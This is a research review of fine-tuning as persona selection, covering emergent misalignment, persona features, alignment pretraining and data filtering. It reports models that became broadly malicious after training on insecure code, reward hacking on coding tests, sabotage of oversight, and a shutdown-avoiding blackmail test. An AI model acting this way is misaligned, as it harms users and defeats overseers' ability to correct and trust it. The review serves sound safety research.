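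### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would respond to the example's prompt in that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

A stricter claim is that fine-tuning works like conditioning a probability distribution. On this view, the base model gives each possible character a prior probability. Each training example then raises the probability of the characters who were likely to write it and lowers the probability of the rest, as Bayes' rule requires. Korbak and colleagues applied the same rule to whole texts, whereas here it applies to the unseen character who writes them.

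Suppose the Assistant has a 98% chance of being helpful, a 1.5% chance of being careless and a 0.5% chance of being malicious. When a user asks for ordinary code, these characters write insecure code with probabilities of 1%, 30% and 50%. After one insecure answer, multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.0098, 0.0045 and 0.0025. Dividing each product by their total, 0.0168, gives the characters' new probabilities. The same calculation applies to each further answer, as long as each character's answers are independent of one another.

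| Training examples | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| One insecure answer | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Two insecure answers | 4% | 50% | 46% |
| Three insecure answers | 0.1% | 39% | 61% |
| Any number, if the user asked for insecure code | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

All three characters are about equally likely to write insecure code on request, so the example doesn't help to tell them apart, and the last row doesn't change. Developers use this in inoculation prompting, where they rewrite the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour so that it no longer suggests a bad character.

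The same arithmetic applies to a mixture of secure and insecure code. Suppose the helpful character writes secure code 99% of the time, the careless one 70% and the malicious one 50%. Over thousands of examples, the careless character becomes more probable than the helpful one once about 9% of the answers are insecure, and the malicious character becomes more probable than the careless one at about 40%.

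The account also covers cases unrelated to harm. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to act as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

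### Emergent misalignment

The best-known test of these ideas came from an accidental discovery by Betley and colleagues in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure better shows how broad the change was, because nobody picked those 48 questions for producing bad answers. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so learning to write flawed code can't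 explain it. The persona account predicts this result, because the new context changed the apparent intent of the code's author.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect when they trained models on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training.

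They also varied the share of bad examples. For health advice, 25% was enough to cause misalignment, while code took 75% and even then the effect was mild. The worked example's 40% falls between these, but its probabilities are invented, so the match means little. In both the worked example and the real data, though, a small share of bad examples produced no visible misalignment.

Wang and colleagues then used RL to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on another identity, such as a "bad boy" persona. Versions without safety training became much more misaligned than safety-trained ones, although SFT on bad answers had produced no such gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when a model learns from its own samples. We would expect this from the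 argument about coverage, because a model that produces malicious answers more often gives RL more of them to reinforce.

A sceptic could object that the persona account would have worked just as well if GPT-4o had merely become sloppy, since careless programmers presumably write far more insecure code than saboteurs do. In the worked example, if the careless character writes insecure code 50% of the time and the malicious one 30%, their probabilities after two examples are 87% and 10%. But the training answers inserted flaws for no apparent reason, which looks more like sabotage than haste. The bird names are also hard to explain in any other way, because hardly anyone uses them today. Still, until researchers measure these probabilities in a base model before fine-tuning it, the account will be better for explaining results than for predicting them.

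The control may not hold in smaller models either. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code and on the same kind of code with an educational framing. The insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. On a more sensitive measure, based on the direction of the first training step, the insecure code did push the model more strongly towards misalignment. But the difference was only about 7% of the push that both sets shared, and harmless chat data pushed harder than either. In this model, most of the drift had little to do with what the training data implied about its author.

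### Features that represent characters

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Du and colleagues used to study formatting. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activations had increased most after training on bad answers. They then added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and identified the ten with the strongest effect.

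They named the strongest of these features "toxic persona". In text like that used for pre-training, it responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in testing. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that features tied to a helpful assistant have the opposite effect.

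In *Persona vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and others found directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, fine-tuning and prompting both shift a model along these directions. Prompting is literally conditioning, so the shared directions support the idea that fine-tuning works similarly.

Evidence also suggests that models form such representations before post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that different traits were already distinguishable in the earliest saved versions of the models it studied, although the directions in activations for these traits kept changing before they settled. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple classifier could read emotional content from base models as accurately as from tuned ones. Base models also have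 what Anthropic calls the "Assistant Axis", a direction closely associated with helpful, professional human characters.

To test whether a direction already present in a model's activations causes emergent misalignment, Nadaf looked for one before fine-tuning the model on bad advice. Nadaf ran the model on the same replies twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful, and derived a small set of directions from the differences in activations. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the derived directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

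This is good evidence of a cause, but it is unclear what the removal took away. The model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, so it may have lost the ability to play any bad character. Nadaf took the directions from a model that had already been post-trained, so they may not come from pre-training.

These methods probably find reused features more easily than new ones. Marks and colleagues warn that features a model keeps from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it learns later. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pre-training data, which makes this bias more likely. The highlighted features also aren't typical of the changes overall. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play grew in all four models tested, but most of the features with the largest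 changes concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens.

Other researchers have found features that exist only after post-training. In one study they made up less than 1% of all features, but some of them govern when a model refuses a request.

### Why the broad change comes more easily

Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. An example of the confined kind would be a model that is trained on bad car advice and learns only to give bad advice about cars.

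The Bayesian account explains why this might be so. Suppose a malicious character has a prior of 0.5%, and a character who lies about cars but is otherwise decent has a prior of one in a million. If both are equally likely to write the bad car advice, the malicious character stays 5,000 times more likely however much of that advice is in the training data. Only examples on other subjects can change that ratio. If the malicious character would answer half of the questions on other subjects well, and the otherwise decent character would answer all of them well, it takes 13 good answers to make the otherwise decent character more likely. This is a version of the claim about defaults, because the prior determines which character is more likely when the training data don't distinguish between them.

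*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject, and none fitted the training data equally well while leaving the model better aligned elsewhere. Wang and colleagues see their RL result as further evidence, because a reward carries far less information than a written answer but still produced broad misalignment. By the formula at the start of the report, specifying a character with a prior of 0.5% takes only 7.6 bits.

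Harmless habits can spread as well. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case at OpenAI in which RL rewarded metaphors about creatures when a prompt asked for a nerdy persona. The chatbot then began to mention goblins under other prompts, where they were out of place. This would hardly count as misalignment, so a trait doesn't have to be malicious to spread.

Zhao and colleagues think that a default persona affects a model's behaviour under every prompt, and that a trained behaviour spreads to other prompts when training changes this persona. They trained 120 models, covering four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins), 15 system prompts and two starting models. For each system prompt, they compared the starting model's activations under that prompt and under its default prompt. The more similar the activations were, the further the trained behaviour spread,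 with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers then increased this similarity directly by training a model to respond to a "playful" prompt much as it did to the default one. When they later taught the model sycophancy under the playful prompt, it spread further to other prompts. The gap between the rate of sycophancy under the playful prompt and under others shrank from 26 percentage points to 5.6.

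Zhao and colleagues limited this spread with a KL penalty that keeps a chosen persona close to its starting point. In an RL experiment, the penalty cut the rate of reward hacking (cheating on coding tests) from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, while preserving the gain in accuracy. A developer can therefore override the prior's bias toward broad change, but has to know which persona to protect.

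### Where the Bayesian picture fails

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that a change of persona is the wrong explanation for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, then tested them on hundreds of ordinary prompts. Answers tended to be less harmful the further a prompt was from the training data, as measured in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. If training had switched the model to an evil character, harm shouldn't fall with distance in this way.

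That correlation exaggerates how predictable any single answer is, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. They also compared the fine-tuned models with models they had only prompted to be evil. The correlation for the prompted models averaged only −0.08 but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In one of the four models, a prompted persona faded with distance about as much as a trained one did.

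Li and colleagues' other results are harder for a simple persona account to explain. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average, although the content presumably implied similar intentions. They also tried to reduce misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a direction found in a model trained on insecure code, but misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also reports that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar structure.

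A defender of the persona account can answer that there is no single evil character. Wang and colleagues found that different training data activate different mixtures of persona features. A character who gives reckless advice may also behave normally when asked to translate a sentence. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because with enough specialised characters it could fit any pattern of generalisation.

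Strict conditioning also has trouble explaining how quickly models recover. Bayes' rule gives old and new examples equal weight, so with the numbers in the worked example, it would take about 59,000 secure answers to undo 6,000 insecure ones. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to almost eliminate misalignment in GPT-4o, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. Fine-tuning evidently gives recent examples far more weight than Bayes' rule would. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very fast recovery at first, but traced much of it to differences in answer length, so part of the speed may not reflect a change of character.

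### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict view of fine-tuning as conditioning is somewhat too strong, partly because of a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. The task is to work out the probability that two dice add up to seven if the coin lands heads, and to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result of the flip, and the model has to continue the user's text.

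A pure text predictor completing a user's message about a fair coin flip should give heads and tails about the same chance. The base model typically did so across 50 versions of a test in which each side of the coin stood for a different task. The versions used different tasks and swapped which side stood for which. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the side that stood for the task it preferred. In one example, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its preference affected the user's words even though they are far from anything covered by its training to write the Assistant's replies.

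This is evidence against the claim about defaults, at least for this habit. Post-training changed what the model did in a situation outside that training, and the change matched the Assistant's preferences. Similarly, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given a document of instructions for making anthrax to continue, it always changes the subject. In other cases the base model's habits persist. When the same researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file.

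The coin-flip result has several possible explanations. The Assistant's traits may carry over into every character the model simulates, or the model may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The model itself may have acquired preferences. Or post-training may have taught the model to avoid any text that leads towards harm, which wouldn't require preferences. Repeating the test with two harmless tasks, one of which the Assistant likes less, would help rule out this last explanation.

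### Whether all goals belong to a character

If the Assistant's character explained everything a model does, developers could make the model safe by giving the Assistant good aims. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much it does explain. At one extreme, the model has no goals of its own and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. At the other, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

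An intermediate view is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. A developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would mislead users even though neither character is dishonest, so someone who examined the characters for dishonesty would find none.

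On other views, an actor with its own aims might be playing the Assistant, or the model might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant later goes bad. Marks and colleagues say the evidence so far doesn't settle which of these views is right.

They give two reasons to expect characters to explain most of a model's goal-directed behaviour. First, if post-training mostly elicits existing abilities, it will mostly use the agents that the model already simulates. Second, people could plausibly behave in the ways that developers reward, so adapting an existing character is a simpler way to fit the training than building a new source of goals. But simplicity doesn't guarantee that training will adapt a character. RL can produce goal-directed play in a network that has never learned any characters, as it did with AlphaZero.

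### Whether larger RL runs weaken the prior

Both of these reasons may weaken as developers spend more on RL. Marks and colleagues expect much larger training runs to give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character. They add that persona selection didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is their impression and they didn't measure it.

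A rough count of information suggests that a large RL run does more than select a character the model learned in pre-training. Picking one character out of a billion takes about 30 bits. An RL run that samples ten million answers and scores each as right or wrong could supply up to ten million bits, though usually far fewer. Any further information the model absorbs might only improve its skills and leave its character unchanged, or it might gradually reshape the Assistant until it no longer resembles anyone in the training text.

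One of Wang and colleagues' experiments may show an early stage of such a change. They trained a model with RL on real coding tasks in a way that led it to cheat. The model gave no malicious answers on their main test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature also became more active, so a familiar character may still have been involved.

Researchers could get better evidence by repeating the tests for persona features and the coin-flip test on checkpoints saved throughout a long RL run. If the prior's influence were weakening, traits that usually occur together in people would start to appear separately in the model. For instance, the model might become more deceptive without any change in the features that represent deceptive characters in ordinary text.

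## What happens when the pre-training data are changed

Most of the evidence about character so far comes from finding a habit in a finished model and looking for the text that might have caused it. A more direct test is to train models that differ only in their pre-training text, give them identical post-training and compare them. If they differ by more than two runs on the same text normally would, the text is the cause. Experiments with controlled mixtures of pre-training text have already shown such effects in mathematical reasoning, and researchers have now applied the same test to character and factual knowledge.

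The main drawback is cost. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put the price of training one model with 6.9 billion weights at about $35,000. That is far less than a leading model costs, but enough that researchers often train only one model on each version of the data. They then can't tell how much two runs on the same text would differ, so they can't be confident that a small difference between models comes from the change in data.

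### Text about AI systems

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive or overthrow their makers, and a base model prompted to continue the words of an "AI assistant" may draw on it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Anthropic blamed such stories for a test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut it down. Testing this kind of explanation requires changing the pre-training data.

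Tice and colleagues trained four versions of one model, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. They trained one version on ordinary text. For another, they used a keyword filter to remove documents about AI and documents about other intelligent non-humans behaving badly, which together made up about 9% of the web text. For the remaining two, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned action in one version's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

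The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly substitute its own. Of the questions, 2,671 were based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

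The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. For the last column, all four versions went through the same post-training and had a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Pre-training text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, unmatched questions | After post-training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
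| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Tice and colleagues call the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows when told to act as a given persona its "alignment prior". The first two columns show this prior for an AI persona. Adding aligned examples changed the prior much more than removing text about AI did, and the change carried over to questions with no matching documents. General ability fell only slightly, with average scores on seven standard benchmarks dropping by two to four percentage points.

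Post-training used about two million example conversations, then pairs of better and worse answers. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, and had little to do with deception or power-seeking by the model itself. The questions therefore tested situations that post-training had largely not covered, and a 1% change in the pre-training text still made a difference of 25 percentage points in them. This experiment is the most direct support for the claim about defaults.

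### What the questions can show

A model that answers at random chooses the misaligned action half the time, which makes the ordinary model's 45% hard to interpret. A model would get that score if it answered at random on nine questions in ten and chose the aligned action on the tenth. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position, so some of its apparent misalignment may come from difficulty with the test format.

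But guessing can't explain the 9%. It also can't explain why a version trained on the misaligned examples only in a short extra stage at the end of base training chose the misaligned action 74% of the time. So the documents can move a model in either direction.

It is less clear that the aligned documents changed the model's character in general. There were about 2,800 of them for each matched question, and even the textbook questions concern the same worries about AI as the documents. When Tice and colleagues replaced these documents with fiction about good AI systems, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the misalignment rate fell much less. The aligned documents also barely affected the model's scores on a standard personality test. And when the researchers fine-tuned all four versions of the model on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them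 became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on the aligned documents.

The documents may therefore have taught the model how an AI behaves in a certain kind of dilemma, without giving it a good character that carries over to other situations. That could still be useful, since safety researchers worry most about these dilemmas.

Another result in the study suggests that a developer could reach a similar score without changing the pre-training text in this way. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action on only 8% of the matched questions under the same prompt, although it wasn't trained on the synthetic documents. It differs from the four versions in both pre-training and post-training, so the comparison can't show why its rate was so low, but it suggests that the 34% was partly due to a weakness of the study's own model and its post-training.

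Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent over many steps, which their models were too weak to do. Their post-training also included no RL on problems with checkable answers, although leading developers now use a lot of it.

### Misaligned examples that made a model safer

After post-training, the model that had been trained on misaligned examples throughout pre-training chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. It had been the worst of the four base models but was now the second best. Without any system prompt, the figures were 27% and 35%, so the special prompt doesn't explain the reversal.

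Timing mattered a great deal. When the misaligned examples appeared only during mid-training or only in the short stage after it, the post-trained models chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model did, 42% and 43% of the time respectively.

Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on many examples of bad behaviour learns to represent it clearly, which makes it easier to find and suppress in post-training. This is plausible, since it's hard to give someone precise instructions to avoid fraud if they have never heard of it. But it doesn't explain everything, because this version's misalignment rate dropped sharply near the start of mid-training, before any post-training and while the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. The researchers have no clear explanation for the drop, and with only one run per version, it could also be an accident of training.

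If the reversal is real, it complicates the claim about defaults. The pre-training text did affect the finished model, but in the opposite direction to what the base model's behaviour suggested. A developer who sampled the four base models and discarded the worst would have lost a better starting point than the model trained on ordinary text. A base model's response to post-training may be what matters, and its answers beforehand may be a poor predictor of that response.

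### Stronger models and other kinds of post-training

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same idea on a much stronger model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers started with copies of a model that had finished ordinary pre-training. Using about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, they trained one copy on aligned examples and another on misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

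On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies' final scores were in the expected order but closer together. On most of the chat tests, which covered topics such as deception and blackmail, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests where the model acts as an agent, including coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the average scores did not differ significantly.

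One explanation is that documents about misalignment make the subject more salient to a model, whichever choice the AI in them makes. OpenAI also suggests that such documents may make a model better at detecting when it is being tested, which would improve its scores without improving its behaviour. Either way, the AI's choice in the documents made little difference except on questions that resembled them. But the experiment added the documents only at the end of pre-training and used about 340 million tokens, so it doesn't show what would happen if more were added or if they were added earlier.

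Anthropic's researchers have been more successful with documents that explain principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a constitution, a written statement of how a model should behave. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that this improved how the models behaved as agents in situations outside their training, and that the improvement could survive later RL.

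Baines and colleagues then looked for the point where such effects break down, using models of up to 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. The AI can either follow a charter, which shares out work by fixed rules, or hire the cheapest crew. They trained one copy of each model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who save money. The charter was fictional, so the models could not have learned it from ordinary pre-training text.

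Both copies then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the researchers tested the largest model on cases where the motives conflicted, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the money-saving copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The same fine-tuning had produced opposite behaviour, as expected if the claim about defaults is right.

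The documents had contained 190 million tokens. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive. After this change, the charter copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the money-saving copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

Baines and colleagues treat this as a sign that motives learned from documents are brittle, which matters in practice because real post-training data are full of small mistakes. But the Bayesian account of fine-tuning predicts much the same result. The 8,028 ambiguous examples fitted both motives equally well, so they left the effect of the earlier documents unchanged, and only the other 164 carried any information about motive. The result limits the claim about defaults to cases where post-training gives no evidence about motive, and shows that a little such evidence can override the default.

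Even when the fine-tuning examples did not cover a behaviour, the documents did not always determine it. The charter had seven clauses, and in a further experiment the fine-tuning examples illustrated only five. Training on documents about the charter before fine-tuning raised the largest model's success on the other two clauses from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two clauses without worked examples. In a similar experiment with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of its rules made the models less likely to use the rest.

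RL also weakened the effect. In one model, the charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned the task from examples, but by only 8 when it learned by RL without written reasoning. A likely reason is that hiring the cheapest crew earned the same reward on the training cases and is a much easier rule to apply. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew anyway, so asking a model about its principles is a poor way to check whether it acts on them.

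### Whether the text has to come early

Tice and colleagues' results suggest that developers can mostly get the same effect by adding documents only at the end of pre-training, which would let them try out many versions without starting again. The base model given aligned examples only in the short last stage chose the misaligned action 1% of the time, against 9% for the one given them throughout. After post-training, without a system prompt, the figures were 15% and 13%. A version trained on them only during mid-training did less well, at 24%. Both late versions used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

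In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion with a stricter comparison. They had a language model, guided by a constitution, write short first-person reflections on about a tenth of the documents in a pre-training set. A reflection on a violent text might explain why the violence was wrong. A special token marked the start of each reflection, and the same token later marked the assistant's replies to users. Pre-training on this data therefore taught a model to write as the persona that post-training would turn into the assistant.

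One three-billion-parameter model was trained on the reflections throughout 500 billion tokens of pre-training, and another was trained on the same reflections only near the end. Both models learned to predict exactly the same tokens and had identical post-training, so the main difference between them was when the reflections appeared.

The model trained on the reflections early followed the constitution more closely and chose fewer risky actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. When values conflicted, it prioritised truthfulness and justice, whereas the late model and the models trained without reflections favoured learning and creativity. But the late model resisted jailbreaks at least as well. This may be because refusing a harmful request is a simpler habit that recent training can supply, while weighing values against each other draws on more of what the model has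 learned.

The early model led on the dilemmas by about 4 percentage points in a smaller pair of models, trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points in the larger pair. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, and model size and the amount of training text changed together, but the results give no sign that the benefit disappears with scale.

The two studies may disagree because they tested different things. Tice and colleagues' documents closely resembled their test questions, so adding the documents late could be enough. The reflections that Minder and colleagues added did not cover the test dilemmas, so the model had to extend its values to new cases, and long exposure may help more with that. This would fit OpenAI's finding that documents added late had little effect on unfamiliar tests, though that model differed in many other ways.

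The early text needed matching post-training to have its full effect. Minder and colleagues got their main results by post-training on answers written in the same voice as the reflections. When they used the original answers to the same prompts, much of the benefit disappeared. A model can evidently learn a good persona in pre-training and still not show it when answering as the assistant.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

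A model pre-trained on data filtered to remove text about AI still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time. Filtering works better on specialised facts, probably because fewer other texts teach the same thing. A model can learn about treachery from novels, but it can learn the details of a technical procedure only from text that contains them or enough information to work them out.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by removing text related to biological threats before pre-training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models trained on the filtered data knew much less about the subject but were not noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning these models on text about biological threats. The models were substantially resistant to this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens,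 roughly the length of two thousand books.

A few demonstrations often restored the skills that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked behind a password, because the models still had those skills, whereas the filtered models had to learn the material almost from the beginning. This gives filtering an advantage for developers who release a model's weights, because anyone can fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals.

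However, filtering only makes the missing knowledge harder to restore. Training on more or better text would presumably teach a filtered model what it lacks. Supplying the information in the prompt is easier, and when O'Brien and colleagues did this, as a search tool might, the filtered models could still use it. Filtering had removed facts but left the general ability to read and reason. It may therefore offer little protection when a model is connected to the internet, unless the developer also controls what the model can look up.

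Removing whole documents discards useful text, since a long article on public health may contain only a few dangerous sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) instead removes individual tokens. For the same reduction in the unwanted capability, this preserved more of the useful capabilities than removing whole documents did. The method became more effective as models grew, resisted attempts to fine-tune the capability back in, and worked with imperfect labels.

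The paper's classifier looks for tokens related to a dangerous subject, which are not necessarily the tokens that make a model dangerous. The word "virus" in a news report is related to biology but doesn't teach a dangerous skill, while general chemistry might contribute to one without being flagged. The paper calls filtering a blunt instrument for this reason and recommends combining it with safeguards added after pre-training. In its experiments, training the model to refuse could add to the protection from filtering.

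### Models trained only on old text

Training a model only on text from before a certain date excludes everything that people discovered or invented afterwards, not just one subject as a filter does. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions (Boing Boing, *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930*, 2026). Digital computers did not yet exist, so the training text contained no computer programs unless later text slipped in.

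The team nevertheless tested whether the model could write a program, by putting a few short Python programs in the prompt and asking for new ones. *Introducing talkie* reports that such models can solve some of these problems, but do far worse than models trained on web text, which includes a lot of code.

In one task, the model received a program that encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and had to write the program that decodes it. A correct answer can copy the encoder almost exactly and shift the letters back instead of forward. This requires some understanding of how to reverse an operation, which a reader could learn from old books on arithmetic or ciphers. It requires much less knowledge of Python, because the encoder already contains nearly all the code needed.

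Talkie could do some programming even though nothing in its training text was about programming. A few examples in the prompt were enough for it to connect a new notation to ideas it had already learned. But it did much worse than models trained on the web, which shows how little of pre-training a few examples can replace. Programmers rely on thousands of conventions that no one could deduce, and a short prompt has room for only a few.

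The natural next step is to fine-tune talkie on programs and see how quickly it learns. For comparison, the team has also released a model with the same design and amount of training computation, but trained on modern text, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. SFT would almost certainly teach talkie to program given enough code, so researchers could measure how much more code it needs than the modern model, either in examples or as excess description length. The size of the difference would show whether learning to program depends mostly on general reasoning (if small) or on specific knowledge (if large).

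The base model is a better starting point for this than the chat version. The chat version learned to follow instructions partly from old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias, but its training also used a language model to judge its answers. If that judge was a modern model, its preferences could have introduced a little modern influence.

### Whether models drift back to their pre-training

All the experiments above compare models soon after post-training. A stronger version of the claim about defaults is that the prior still influences a model later, so that any further training tends to bring back its old behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*.

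They measure the compression rate, which is the number of bits needed to store a text using the model's predictions, divided by the text's original length. As with excess description length, better predictions mean fewer bits. The researchers consider a model trained on a large pre-training set and a small alignment set, and ask how a little new data changes its compression of each. In their analysis, the two rates change in inverse proportion to the sizes of the sets. If the pre-training set is 100 times larger, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 100 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

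The derivation assumes that the model learns from all three sets together, so that each set's influence depends on its size. In practice, developers train on the sets one after another, and more recent data usually have far more influence than their size would suggest. In the shipping experiment, for example, 164 examples reversed a model's preference. Ji and colleagues consider a different assumption, about how probability is spread over the possible texts, to be the theory's main limitation.

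The researchers also ran two kinds of experiment. In the first, they fine-tuned a model, saved a version after each third of the data, and had each version answer new prompts. They then trained the earlier versions on the later ones' answers (forwards) and the later versions on the earlier ones' answers (backwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on one set of instructions, for example, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards.

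These results don't show that the model was returning to its pre-trained state. Every version compared had already had some fine-tuning, so none of the backward steps led to the base model. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If a model's early answers are simpler than its later ones, any model would learn them more easily, whether or not that meant moving backwards. Some of the differences are also tiny, the smallest being 0.1719 against 0.1721.

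In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of desirable behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Performance dropped quickly at first and then levelled off. Models that had seen more good examples dropped faster and ended up lower. They may have dropped faster only because they started higher, but that wouldn't explain why they ended up below the others. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training.

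If a model becomes unsafe after further training on examples of unsafe answers, it might be reverting towards what it learned in pre-training, or it might just be learning from the examples. Distinguishing between these explanations requires further training that is unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of general multiple-choice questions and Python code, which had nothing to do with alignment. If the pre-training prior still influenced behaviour, each model's misalignment rate should have moved back towards its base-model level, but none did. The model trained on misaligned examples is the most informative case, because post-training had cut its rate from 51% to well under 30%, which left plenty of room for it to rise again.

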